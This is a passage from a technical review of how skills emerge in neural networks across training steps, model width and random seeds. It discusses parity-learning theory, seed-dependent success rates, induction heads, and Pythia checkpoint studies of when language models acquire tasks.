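Each skill follows a logistic curve as training steps increase. With unlimited steps, it instead rises in a short straight ramp as width increases and its four neurons become available.

Every skill, common or rare, rises from 10% to 90% over a 1.93-fold increase in training steps. Across model sizes, the same rise always takes 3.2 neurons of width, which is a 1.7-fold increase for the second skill but an increase of less than 2% for the fiftieth. On a logarithmic axis, a rare skill therefore appears abruptly across model sizes, even though its curve within a training run is no steeper than any other skill's. This means that the steepness of a skill's training curve doesn't show how abruptly the skill appears across model sizes, or vice versa.

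A skill's strength follows a third curve as the number of training examples grows. If a skill needs 800 examples and the training set contains $d$ of them, Nam and colleagues' formula for its strength after unlimited training is $1-\sqrt{1-d/800}$. With 400 examples the skill reaches 29% of full strength, and the last 40 examples raise it from 78% to 100%. The figure of 800 comes from a fit to a network that learned a single parity. At the frequencies in the table, a training set needs about 1,350 examples to include 800 of skill 1, and about 17,700 to include 800 of skill 5. When a skill had few examples, its strength in real networks rose more abruptly than in the formula. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise.

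The ramp in width is the least reliable of the three. For 10 hidden neurons, it predicts full strength for two skills, half strength for the third and none for the rest. In nine of ten runs at that width, the third skill ended at a strength between about 0.5 and 0.9, though in one of those nine the network did not learn the second skill. In the remaining run, the network did not learn the third skill but learned the fourth to a strength of 0.78.

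### Too few steps or too little width

Let one unit of time be the number of steps that skill 1 takes to reach half strength. A model with room for $m$ skills that trains for $T$ units learns about

$$\min\left(m,\;T^{1/(\alpha+1)}\right)$$

of them. The smaller number decides, and the other resource is partly wasted.

With $\alpha=0.6$, a model with room for 20 skills that trains for 14 units learns five. Doubling its size leaves it with five, but doubling its training steps gives it eight. A model with room for five skills that trains for 28 units also learns five. Doubling its size gives it eight, but doubling its training steps leaves it with five. Skill 6 is time-limited in the larger model and capacity-limited in the smaller one, although both finish training with the same five skills and the same loss.

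Suppose a laboratory trains a whole series for 14 units. The scaling curve rises up to the model with room for five skills and is flat beyond it, since every larger model runs out of steps before the sixth. (This depends on the assumption that size doesn't speed up learning. If larger models learn faster, extra width helps a little even when steps are scarce.)

Compute goes furthest at the boundary between the two regimes, where the run ends just as the model learns the last skill it has room for. That is the condition $N^{\alpha+1}\approx T$. Since $C=NT$, it means

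$$N\propto C^{1/(\alpha+2)},\qquad T\propto C^{(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+2)}.$$

Going from skill 1 to skill 5 along this path takes 5 times the parameters and $5^{1.6}\approx13$ times the steps, so $5^{2.6}\approx66$ times the compute.

A model series on this path would have a budget exponent of $b=\alpha+1$ in the notation of the previous section, and its jumps would depend on both model size and training steps. For example, a model with room for four skills trains for 9.2 units and doesn't learn skill 5, while a model with room for five trains for 13 units and does. Training the smaller model for longer wouldn't help, because it has no room for skill 5. Training the larger model for only 9.2 units would raise skill 5 from a strength of one thousandth to only about 11%. An experimenter who ran only the first test would conclude that size caused the jump, and one who ran only the second would attribute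 it to the extra steps.

For $\alpha=0.083$ the best budget would grow as $N^{1.08}$, close to the Chinchilla rule of raising tokens in proportion to parameters. I give this agreement little weight because the estimate of $\alpha$ is rough. Michaud and colleagues also compared size and data exponents from several earlier studies with their theory, and found the numbers too messy to support or contradict it.

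### A proof for a network that has to find its skills

In Nam and colleagues' model, training only has to strengthen skills that are already built in. The skills never interact, so the model can't represent an ability that combines several of them non-linearly. A real network has to discover each parity. Nam and colleagues fitted three constants for that case (the slowdown by a factor of 22, the 800 examples and the four neurons) and speculated that discovery happens in stages too.

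*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result without built-in skills. The target is a sum of many "teacher" neurons that respond to perpendicular directions in the input, and the $p$-th neuron has a strength proportional to $p^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1/2$. A two-layer "student" network with $m$ neurons trains on one fresh, normally distributed example per step. With the activation function used, finding even a single direction involves a long plateau.

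They show that, with high probability, the student finds each direction at a sharply defined time. Just before that time a student neuron has almost no overlap with the direction, and just after it the overlap is nearly complete. The window between the two is a vanishing fraction of the wait as the input dimension grows. At a constant learning rate the $p$-th direction takes a number of steps proportional to $p^{\beta}$, and, up to constants and logarithms, the loss is

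$$L\approx m^{-(2\beta-1)}+\left(\frac{T}{T_1}\right)^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta},$$

where $T_1$ is roughly the time at which the student finds the first direction. One term depends only on width and the other only on steps, so the two regimes reappear.

Several of the student's neurons may be drawn to the same direction, so the proof has to rule out interference between them. While the weights are tiny, the neurons barely affect one another. Once a neuron has captured a direction, that part of the target drops out of the error and no longer attracts the other neurons. Extra neurons speed up learning only by a power of $\log m$, because the best starting point improves only slightly as neurons are added. This fits the levelling off that Barak and colleagues saw in very wide networks.

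The exponents differ slightly from Nam and colleagues'. At $\beta=0.8$ and a constant learning rate, the fifth direction takes 3.6 times as many steps as the first, and under the best split of compute, steps grow as $m^{0.8}$, more slowly than width. Ren and colleagues also consider a learning rate chosen to suit the length of the run, which must be smaller for the student to find weaker directions. The $p$-th direction then takes about $p^{2\beta}$ steps. If $2\beta=\alpha+1$, this gives the same exponents for steps and width as Nam and colleagues' model, and the fifth direction again takes 13 times as many steps as the first. Whether size or steps should grow faster therefore depends partly on how the learning rate is set.

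In a simulation with 1,024 teacher neurons and exact gradients, the separate drops in loss added up to a smooth power law, as predicted. The loss fell slightly faster with compute than the predicted $C^{-1/3}$, which the paper attributes to the finite number of teacher neurons. The proof requires several conditions, none of which describes a transformer trained on text: perpendicular directions that are few compared with the input dimension, very small starting weights, and a student in which each neuron's output weight is tied to the size of its input weights.

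### The same loss without sudden skills

The smooth loss does not require the plateaus. When Nam and colleagues replaced the product $u_kv_k$ with a single weight, the strength of a skill became $1-e^{-\eta p_kT}$, which rises fastest at the first step. All the exponents stayed the same, because they follow from the power law in the frequencies and from each skill's progress depending only on $p_kT$. The shape of the individual curves affects only the constants.

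Bordelon and colleagues model the target as a mixture of infinitely many components rather than as discrete skills, and their network can use only $N$ random combinations of those components. If the variance of the $k$-th component falls as $k^{-q}$ and its share of the loss as $k^{-r}$, with $r-1<2q$, then the total loss falls as $T^{-(r-1)/q}$ when training steps $T$ are scarce and as $N^{-(r-1)}$ when network size $N$ is scarce. For $q=r=1.6$ the exponents are −0.375 and −0.6, the same as Nam and colleagues' for $\alpha=0.6$.

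In this model, learning is gradual both during training and across network sizes. With plenty of data and a large enough network, the error on each component decays exponentially from the start. A random combination overlaps a little with every component, so extra size improves all of them slightly rather than adding a new skill. Larger networks also learn faster, which the models with discrete skills leave out. The two theories differ in how the loss depends on the number of reused examples. For the same values, the exponent is −0.6 for Bordelon and colleagues and −0.375 for Nam and colleagues, because a parity example is informative about only one skill, while an example in the other model carries some information about every component.

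A smooth power law in steps and in size would therefore appear whether a network's skills arrive suddenly or improve gradually from the first step. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring individual skills.

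## Runs that differ only in their seed

The acquisition time $T^*(N)$ has so far stood for a single number at each size, but it varies with the seed and is really a random quantity. Each size therefore has a success rate, which is the chance that a run learns the skill before its training stops:

$$P(N)=\Pr\left[T^*(N)<T(N)\right].$$

A model series with one run per size gets one random outcome at each size. Suppose that 20%, 50% and 80% of runs learn a skill at three neighbouring sizes. Then in 32% of series only the middle and large models have the skill, and in another 32% only the large model does. All three models have it in 8% of series, and none do in another 8%. In the remaining 20%, a smaller model has the skill and a larger one lacks it. Five laboratories that trained the same series with different seeds could easily report three different thresholds.

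### How far the runs spread

Let $s$ be the ratio of the step by which 90% of runs have learned the skill to the step by which 10% have. If $s$ is the same at every size, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% as $T(N)/T^*(N)$ grows by a factor of $s$, where $T^*$ now means the acquisition time of a typical run. Since $T^*$ falls as $N^{-a}$ and the budget $T$ grows as $N^b$, this happens when size increases by a factor of $s^{1/(a+b)}$. This is the formula for the steepness of a single jump, with $s$ in place of $w$.

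| Spread between runs, $s$ | Same budget at every size ($a=0.2$, $b=0$) | Budget proportional to size ($a=0.2$, $b=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5-fold increase in size | 1.2-fold |
| 2 | 32-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 4 | about 1,000-fold | 3.2-fold |

When the improvement within a run is sharp, nearly every finished model either has the skill or lacks it. The average score over many seeds can still rise slowly with model size, because the share of runs that succeed rises slowly.

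Learning times in real runs are skewed. In the million parity runs by Barak and colleagues, none succeeded early, but some took far longer than the typical run. With learning times like these, the success rate stays at zero until the training budget is close to the typical learning time. It then rises quickly at first but takes a long time to reach 100%.

How much runs differ across seeds also depends on the architecture and training settings. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, with 40 seeds. Some runs learned to add new pairs of numbers thousands of epochs before others. When Hu and colleagues restored layer normalisation (a standard component that rescales the activations), reduced the batch size and lowered the learning rate, the network learned about 30 times faster and the runs hardly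 differed.

They also did the reverse with ResNet18, a standard image classifier. With its usual design, 40 seeds gave very similar runs. Without batch normalisation and residual connections, two components that stabilise training, the runs took two routes. The 29 runs on the faster route reached 40% accuracy after about 3,500 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 460. The 12 on the slower route needed about 7,300 steps, with a standard deviation of about 3,000. (The counts add up to more than 40 because a run can take both routes.) If training had stopped at step 5,000, nearly all the fast runs would have reached 40% accuracy but perhaps only a quarter of the slow ones, so the finished models would have formed two groups because of timing alone.

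### Success and failure clusters

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested the finished models on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote the answer backwards and were given hints marking each digit's position, which earlier work had found to help with longer numbers. One set of networks had 1 to 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and the other had six layers with 1 to 12 heads each. They trained 200 seeds at every size. In a second task, networks had to count from one number to another. These networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size.

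At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that handled the longer problems well and one of runs that mostly failed. The most common score jumped sharply at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually across the same sizes. The most common score can jump even if nothing special happens at that size. If failed runs score near zero and successful runs score high, the most common score switches from low to high when the success rate passes roughly one half, even if that rate has only risen from 45% to 55%.

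Zhao and colleagues also compared the scaling curves of individual seeds. Some rose almost in a straight line and others jumped. Random draws from two clusters would produce this mix, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different model sizes. They displayed the most extreme seeds, so the curves show that both shapes can occur but not how often.

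Perhaps the clusters come from the way of scoring. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. A network that gets each of 40 digits right with probability 0.95 would solve about 13% of the problems, and one with probability 0.99 would solve 67%, so a small difference between runs could look large. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a score without a threshold. For each test problem they took the highest loss on any single token, and then averaged over the problems:

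$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L_i(x),$$

where $X$ is the test set and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on the $i$-th token of problem $x$. The two clusters remained on the addition task. On the counting task the failed runs were more spread out, though still visible in the settings where the accuracies had split most clearly. The score depends only on the worst token of each problem, which makes it sensitive to rare errors, but it changes continuously with the network's predictions. All-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation.

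### Where the two clusters begin

In the counting task, no one-layer network of any width could handle the longer sequences, although all of them were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on. In the addition task, the smallest networks also failed, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the network had three layers or two heads. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum size that can learn the task, like the minimum widths for parities. Above that size the success rate rose smoothly, so the most common score jumped only at a larger size.

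The exact minimum is uncertain. A network can't have two and a half layers, so any threshold in depth will look abrupt. An appendix lists two layers among the depths where the addition runs split most clearly, which would put the start of the split below three layers. 200 failures also don't prove that success is impossible, since a success rate of 1% would produce no successes in 200 runs about 13% of the time. I think the experiment shows the success rate rising steeply from near zero, and that calling the smaller networks capacity-limited goes slightly beyond the data.

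The success rate doesn't always increase with size. On the counting task, the average accuracy of four-layer networks fell as they became wider, then rose again. Among runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, the average kept improving with width, so the dip came from a lower success rate. All widths used the same learning rate of 0.001, which may have suited some better than others. A researcher with a single run per size might have wrongly concluded that extra width makes networks worse at counting, rather than less likely to learn it.

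### Reinitialised language models

Training hundreds of language models from scratch is very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from two pretrained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the final attention layer and the output layer of each model new random weights, then continued training all the parameters on news text mixed with practice questions from MMLU. They did this with 80 different random reinitialisations for each mixture.

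With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0% on the test. Guessing between four options gives 25%, so these models were not producing answers in the right format. With 10% MMLU questions, some runs stayed near 0% and others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level in every run with only 10%. The smaller model's loss also split at 10%, and a statistical test for more than one peak rejected a single cluster ($p<0.001$).

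The experiment is much weaker evidence about scale than the addition task. Every run inherited nearly all its weights from the same pretrained model, so changing the seed varied much less than it would in training from scratch. The skill was mostly answering in the right format, and the retrained models did not regain their original MMLU scores. The number of seeds for the larger model is unclear, since one appendix figure lists 20 per mixture.

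The most serious problem is that the smaller model trained for two epochs and the larger one for five. If the two datasets were the same size, five epochs with 10% MMLU questions contain as many of them, counting repeats, as two epochs with 25%, and at 25% every run of the smaller model succeeded too. In Nam and colleagues' model, a skill's progress depends on its share of the data multiplied by the number of steps, so the extra epochs alone could explain why the larger model succeeded every time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but the experiment can't separate size from training time.

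### When each Pythia run learned a task

Studying when models learn a skill requires checkpoints from many runs, which are available for the smaller Pythia models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size and 50 overall, including the originals. The seed changes both the starting weights and the way documents are packed into batches, so differences between runs can come from either.

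These runs are very similar by most measures. At a given size, average accuracy on common benchmarks was consistent across seeds, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training. But runs with the same benchmark score can differ a lot in which questions they answer correctly. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found that it stayed around 0.5 from about step 10,000 onwards. Some of the disagreement is probably noise on questions that the models barely understood.

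Baherwani and colleagues tested ten runs at each of the same five sizes on four kinds of prompt. The model had to repeat a string of digits from earlier in the prompt, complete a word that had already appeared, continue a numbered list, or pick the right person's name to finish a sentence about two people. For each prompt, they searched for the first checkpoint whose most likely next token was correct, and dated the ability to the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before it. The search assumes that a model doesn't later lose the ability, which they report checking. That assumption doesn't hold for every skill, since van der Wal and colleagues found that the smaller models' benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

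Some of the smaller models never learned the digit task, and the others learned it at widely different steps. All ten runs with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The other tasks had a similar pattern, though even small models learned to complete the repeated word early, and most runs at around 124 million parameters still couldn't pick the right name. Every Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps, so longer training can't be why larger models succeed more often. Either they learn sooner, or fewer of their runs get stuck.

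These success rates are rough. A true success rate of 75% would produce ten successes out of ten about 6% of the time. Each rate also depends on a single prompt, and Baherwani and colleagues found that a model could learn different prompts for the same task at different steps. When they tested several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, they could include only the seeds that solved all of them, and their results list seven of the ten. So a size that appeared completely reliable on one prompt was less reliable on a few similar ones.

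### What "abrupt" can mean with these checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues report that the probability of the correct token stays very small and then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints. Such a jump is weak evidence of a sharp transition if it happens early in training and strong evidence if it happens late. After the first thousand steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. On the logistic curve with $w=1.93$, a skill takes 64% as many steps to rise from 10% to 90% as it takes to reach half strength. If it reaches half strength at step 1,500, the rise takes about 950 steps and can fit between two checkpoints. If it reaches half strength at step 50,000, the rise should take about 32,000 steps, so a jump between neighbouring checkpoints would be more than 30 times faster than the curve predicts.

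Measuring the probability of the correct token makes learning look somewhat more sudden. Probability is continuous, but it depends exponentially on the scores that the network gives to the possible tokens. When only one other token is a plausible alternative, the correct token's probability goes from 10% to 90% as the difference between their scores grows by 4.4. If that difference grew steadily over a few thousand steps, the probability would stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise quickly.

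### Moving attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the prompt, replacing only one head's attention pattern (the weights it gives to earlier tokens) with the pattern from the later checkpoint. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads whose attention had only shifted towards the first token, which is common in heads that aren't doing anything useful. Replacing the patterns of the 16 highest-ranked heads together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, and replacing fewer heads helped less.

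So the earlier model could already do most of what the task required once it attended to the right tokens. The result is convincing for a single prompt and a gap of one checkpoint. But Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested, which makes a gain likely. The important heads also varied between prompts. On average, two copying prompts shared 6 of their 16 highest-ranked heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance, and for one seed they shared only 2. The method also can't be applied to a run that never learned the task, because it has no later checkpoint to supply the patterns.

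### A task made of sixteen parities

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also used a task where it is known, the sparse linear map described earlier. This task amounts to 16 separate three-bit parities learned by one network. The parities appear equally often, so frequency can't explain why a run learns one before another. The order and timing of learning changed with the seed.

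The difficulty depends on how many sets of positions the network has to choose from. With 16 input bits, there are 560 sets of three positions and 12,870 sets of eight. Networks learned outputs that depended on three bits, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on outputs that depended on eight. With 32 input bits, they learned almost nothing in that time unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. Only one set contains every bit, and a network's attention starts out roughly even, which is already the right pattern for that set.

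Those failures, like the ones on the rows of coloured cells, were not caused by lack of capacity. A network learned the eight-bit version within 1,000 steps when its attention was biased towards the correct positions.

At a fixed width of 128, splitting the network into more and smaller attention heads sped up learning, and even 128 heads of one dimension each learned the task quickly. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so having more heads makes it likelier that one finds it. This resembles the lucky neurons of Edelman and colleagues. The explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because the loss at the end of training could also be lower if every head learned a little faster. Counting how many seeds succeed with each number of heads would help distinguish the two explanations. Baherwani and colleagues' curves for sparsity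 and depth average only three seeds.

Extra layers had the opposite effect. Networks with one layer reliably learned the linear map, while those with 8 or 12 layers hadn't solved it after 10,000 steps. More layers did help on the task with rows of coloured cells when the network also had to work out which of 64 rules applied. As in the counting task, a larger network can have a lower success rate, depending on what was enlarged.

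### Late runs and stuck runs

If some runs at a given size learn a skill, models of that size can learn it. A failed run at the same size may simply have been late, with an acquisition time beyond the end of training. It may also have settled on a solution that it would never leave. Let $q(N)$ be the share of runs that would learn the skill if they could train forever. Then

$$P(N)=q(N)\,\Pr\left[T^*(N)<T(N)\mid T^*(N)\text{ is finite}\right].$$

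Longer training raises the second factor towards 1 but can't raise the success rate above $q(N)$. The distinction matters for emergence because a small model's unreliability may come from too few training steps or from an unlucky start.

Zhao and colleagues' failures look more like stuck runs. They trained every network until it had converged on the training lengths, and the addition networks had no weight decay. Once a network gets its training problems right, its loss provides little pressure toward a method that also works on longer ones. In another experiment, they trained transformers on invented English sentences to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. The training questions fit two rules, "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main one", but only the second is correct English. With three layers, most of the 80 seeds scored around 70% on sentences where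 the rules disagree. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The runs at 0% had fully learned the wrong rule, and nothing in the training questions favored the correct one.

Even so, this evidence doesn't show that these runs were permanently stuck, because they might have grokked the longer problems with more training. The addition runs lasted 30,000 steps and the counting runs 10,000, both with cosine learning rate decay. Zhao and colleagues didn't extend any failed run, so their success rates may be lower than $q(N)$.

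The failed Pythia runs look more like runs that would have learned with more training. The successful runs learned at widely different steps, and it would be odd if no run could learn after the point where training happened to end. Baherwani and colleagues go further and argue that Zhao and colleagues saw higher success rates at larger sizes because larger models learn faster. That may explain the Pythia results, but it doesn't obviously apply to the addition networks, which had all finished learning their training task and differed in how they had learned it.

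The times at which successful runs learn a task give limited evidence about whether the failed runs were stuck or just late. Suppose six of ten runs learn a task by step 60,000 and the other four still haven't learned it by step 143,000, when training ends. If each remaining run had the same chance of learning at every step, all four would fail only about 0.6% of the time, which suggests they were stuck. But the learning rate follows a cosine decay, and the last 83,000 steps provide only 27% of the run's total learning rate. If the chance of learning is proportional to the learning rate, all four would fail about 25% of the time, so they could easily have been late.

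Neither paper settles the question, because neither trained its failed runs for longer. A good test would be the longer run from scratch described earlier, using the failed runs' own starting weights. Starting weights largely determined when Barak and colleagues' parity runs finished, so reusing them would make the comparison fairer than drawing new seeds. With new seeds, the test would need far more than ten runs per size. An increase from five to eight successes out of ten could easily be chance, but an increase from 100 to 160 out of 200 could not.

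## Language models compared across sizes and checkpoints

Several groups have trained language models of many sizes and saved checkpoints during each run. With these checkpoints, they can track one skill across model sizes and training steps and see how the acquisition time $T^*(N)$ depends on size when models learn from ordinary text.

### Induction heads

If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through one training run each. Some had 1 to 6 layers, and others formed a series from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

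"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as how much better a model predicts a token when it has more preceding text. The score is the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion and then stayed there. During the same period, induction heads formed and the otherwise smooth training loss curve showed a small bump.

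The final score was about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Large models still predicted tokens better at every position in the text, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens.

This skill improves sharply during each run, but its scaling curve is flat from 13 million to 13 billion parameters because all these models learned it after about the same number of tokens and then trained well beyond that point. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the period of sharp improvement covered only 1–2% of the large models' runs.

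The acquisition times are only roughly equal. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model and place the transition between 1 and 3 billion tokens. For the larger series they had at most 15 checkpoints per model, most at double the step count of the previous one, so they could have missed a twofold difference between two models. If $T^*$ falls as $N^{-a}$, a twofold difference across a thousandfold range of sizes means $a=0.1$, and a fourfold difference means $a=0.2$. Size may therefore speed up this transition, but only a little.

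One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their score never rose much. An induction head has to know which token came before each earlier position, and in a standard transformer a head in a lower layer supplies that information. A one-layer model has no lower layer, so on this account neither extra width nor extra training would help. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture. In a transformer, each token has a key, a vector that later positions compare with what they are looking for. They replaced the key of the token at position $j$ with a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

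$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a trainable number for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The skill is therefore capacity-limited in an ordinary one-layer model, and the limit comes from how the layers connect, not from the number of parameters. A scaling curve that included the one-layer models would jump between one layer and two, and that jump would have nothing to do with the length of the plateau in the deeper models.

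The same within-run transition could become a time-limited jump if training tokens increased in proportion to model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model needs 125 million parameters to reach 2.5 billion tokens, and 250 million to reach 5 billion. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model has 111 million parameters and trained on 2.2 billion tokens, so its run may have ended before its induction heads finished forming. This is a rough guess, since batch size also affects the timing and the series differ in their data.

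The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only transformers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They could not run this test on the full-scale models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the causal link on an artificial task. It describes a transformer's training with 19 numbers, three of which together make up an induction head, and the loss dropped when those three grew. When training could change only those three, the head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

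### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined whether other skills also arrive at similar token counts. They tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks: completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", choosing a pronoun that matches a name, giving a war an end year later than its start year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They scored each task by the difference between the values the model assigned to right and wrong answers, which changes continuously.

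All the models except the smallest ended training with about the same performance. Models above 70 million parameters learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, as did models above 160 million on the year task. On the task with two names, the models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Learning time therefore stopped falling beyond a certain size, as it did in Barak and colleagues' very wide parity networks.

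Tigges and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the components the models use. For each size up to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance on a task when activity from a misleading prompt replaces the activity in all other connections. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the names task. Larger models used more components, but mostly of the same kinds. A large model can't learn the tasks sooner unless it also forms these heads sooner.

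The Pythia models had trained on 8 billion tokens by about step 3,800 of 143,000, so their runs lasted at least 37 times the acquisition time. With $a=0.2$, a model would have to be tens of millions of times smaller for its run to end before acquisition. A lack of steps is therefore unlikely to explain the 70-million-parameter model's weaker results, unless the acquisition time rises much faster near the minimum size.

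Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned tasks of this kind earlier on average. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, about the size at which the gains stopped on the names task, so the two results are compatible.

The equal timing is limited evidence. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, which partly explains the flat scaling curves. The Pythia checkpoints around the transitions are at 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so a twofold difference in timing would be hard to see here too. There is only one run per size, so the two largest models could have been slower by chance. Their learning rate was also a quarter lower than the 2.8-billion-parameter model's, which alone lengthens the acquisition time by a third in Nam and colleagues' formula.

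Learning speed on a skill can also level off as models get larger while final scores keep rising. Tigges and colleagues report that models of different sizes learn SciQ, a harder set of science questions, at similar speeds. But Biderman and colleagues found that final accuracy on SciQ, without worked examples, rose from 60% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion.

### Multiplication and the frequency of numbers

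The effect of training time can depend on a model's size. Biderman and colleagues found this when they asked the Pythia models to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50, using a prompt with four worked examples. For each first number, they measured accuracy over all the second numbers and counted how often the first number had occurred in the text the model had been trained on so far. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most frequent tenth of the first numbers and the least frequent tenth.

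| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1.0 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Going from 1.0 billion parameters to 12 billion widens the gap by about 5 points at step 13,000 and by 63 points at the end of training. Training from step 13,000 to the end also widens the gap by 5 points at 1.0 billion parameters. If the effects of size and training simply added up, the largest model would finish with a gap of about 18 points instead of 76.

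Biderman and colleagues describe this as a phase change that occurs after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. On the multiplication task, however, the change in their results is earlier and more gradual. At 2.8 billion parameters, the gap nearly tripled between steps 13,000 and 39,000 and then barely changed until step 65,000. The gap also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, it never exceeded 11 points at 2.8 billion parameters, although it reached 42 at 12 billion.

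The gap is a difference between two accuracies, so it is small when a model fails on all numbers and when it succeeds on all numbers. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did poorly even on addition with 16 worked examples, so their small gaps probably reflect failure. In the models of Michaud and Nam, where a network learns common skills first, the gap should open as the network learns to multiply common numbers and close once it has learned the rare ones. In the two largest models, the gap had opened but not closed by the end of training. Frequency may not be the whole cause, since common numbers such as 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply by. These models also trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, which is shorter, so they began a second pass through it at about step 99,000.

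The 1.0-billion-parameter model might have developed the gap with more training. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had a gap of 34 points at step 39,000, and the smaller model still had a gap of only 13 points after 3.7 times as many steps. If the smaller model was merely late, $a$ would have to be above 1.2 when training is measured in steps. But the learning rate fell during the run, so the extra steps multiplied the learning rate summed over steps by only 2.1. By that measure, $a$ needs to be only about 0.7, which is within the range that the experiments on width suggest. Only a longer run could settle whether the model at this size is limited by training time or by capacity.

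### Loss in place of size and steps

Du and colleagues propose using pretraining loss, the loss on the ordinary text that a language model trains on, as a single measure that combines model size and training time. They trained all their models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). For the three largest runs, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each on 12 benchmarks.

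When they plotted the benchmark scores against the loss at the same checkpoint, the points from all three sizes fell on a single curve for each benchmark. The final checkpoints of the 28 smaller models mostly fell on common curves too. Scores on eight of the benchmarks, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, improved from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four, the exam and school mathematics tests mentioned earlier, stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2.

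Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower pretraining loss. Under this definition, a plateau during a training run and the flat part of a scaling curve both occur because the loss is still above the threshold at which the ability appears.

They also work out what this implies for model size. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

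$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss of an infinitely large model, and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are constants. An ability appears when $L(N)$ falls below a threshold $\eta$. Setting $L(N)=\eta$ and solving for $N$ gives the smallest model that has the ability:

$$N^*=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}.$$

Below $N^*$ the score stays at chance. Above it, the score is $f(L(N))$, where $f$ increases as the loss falls.

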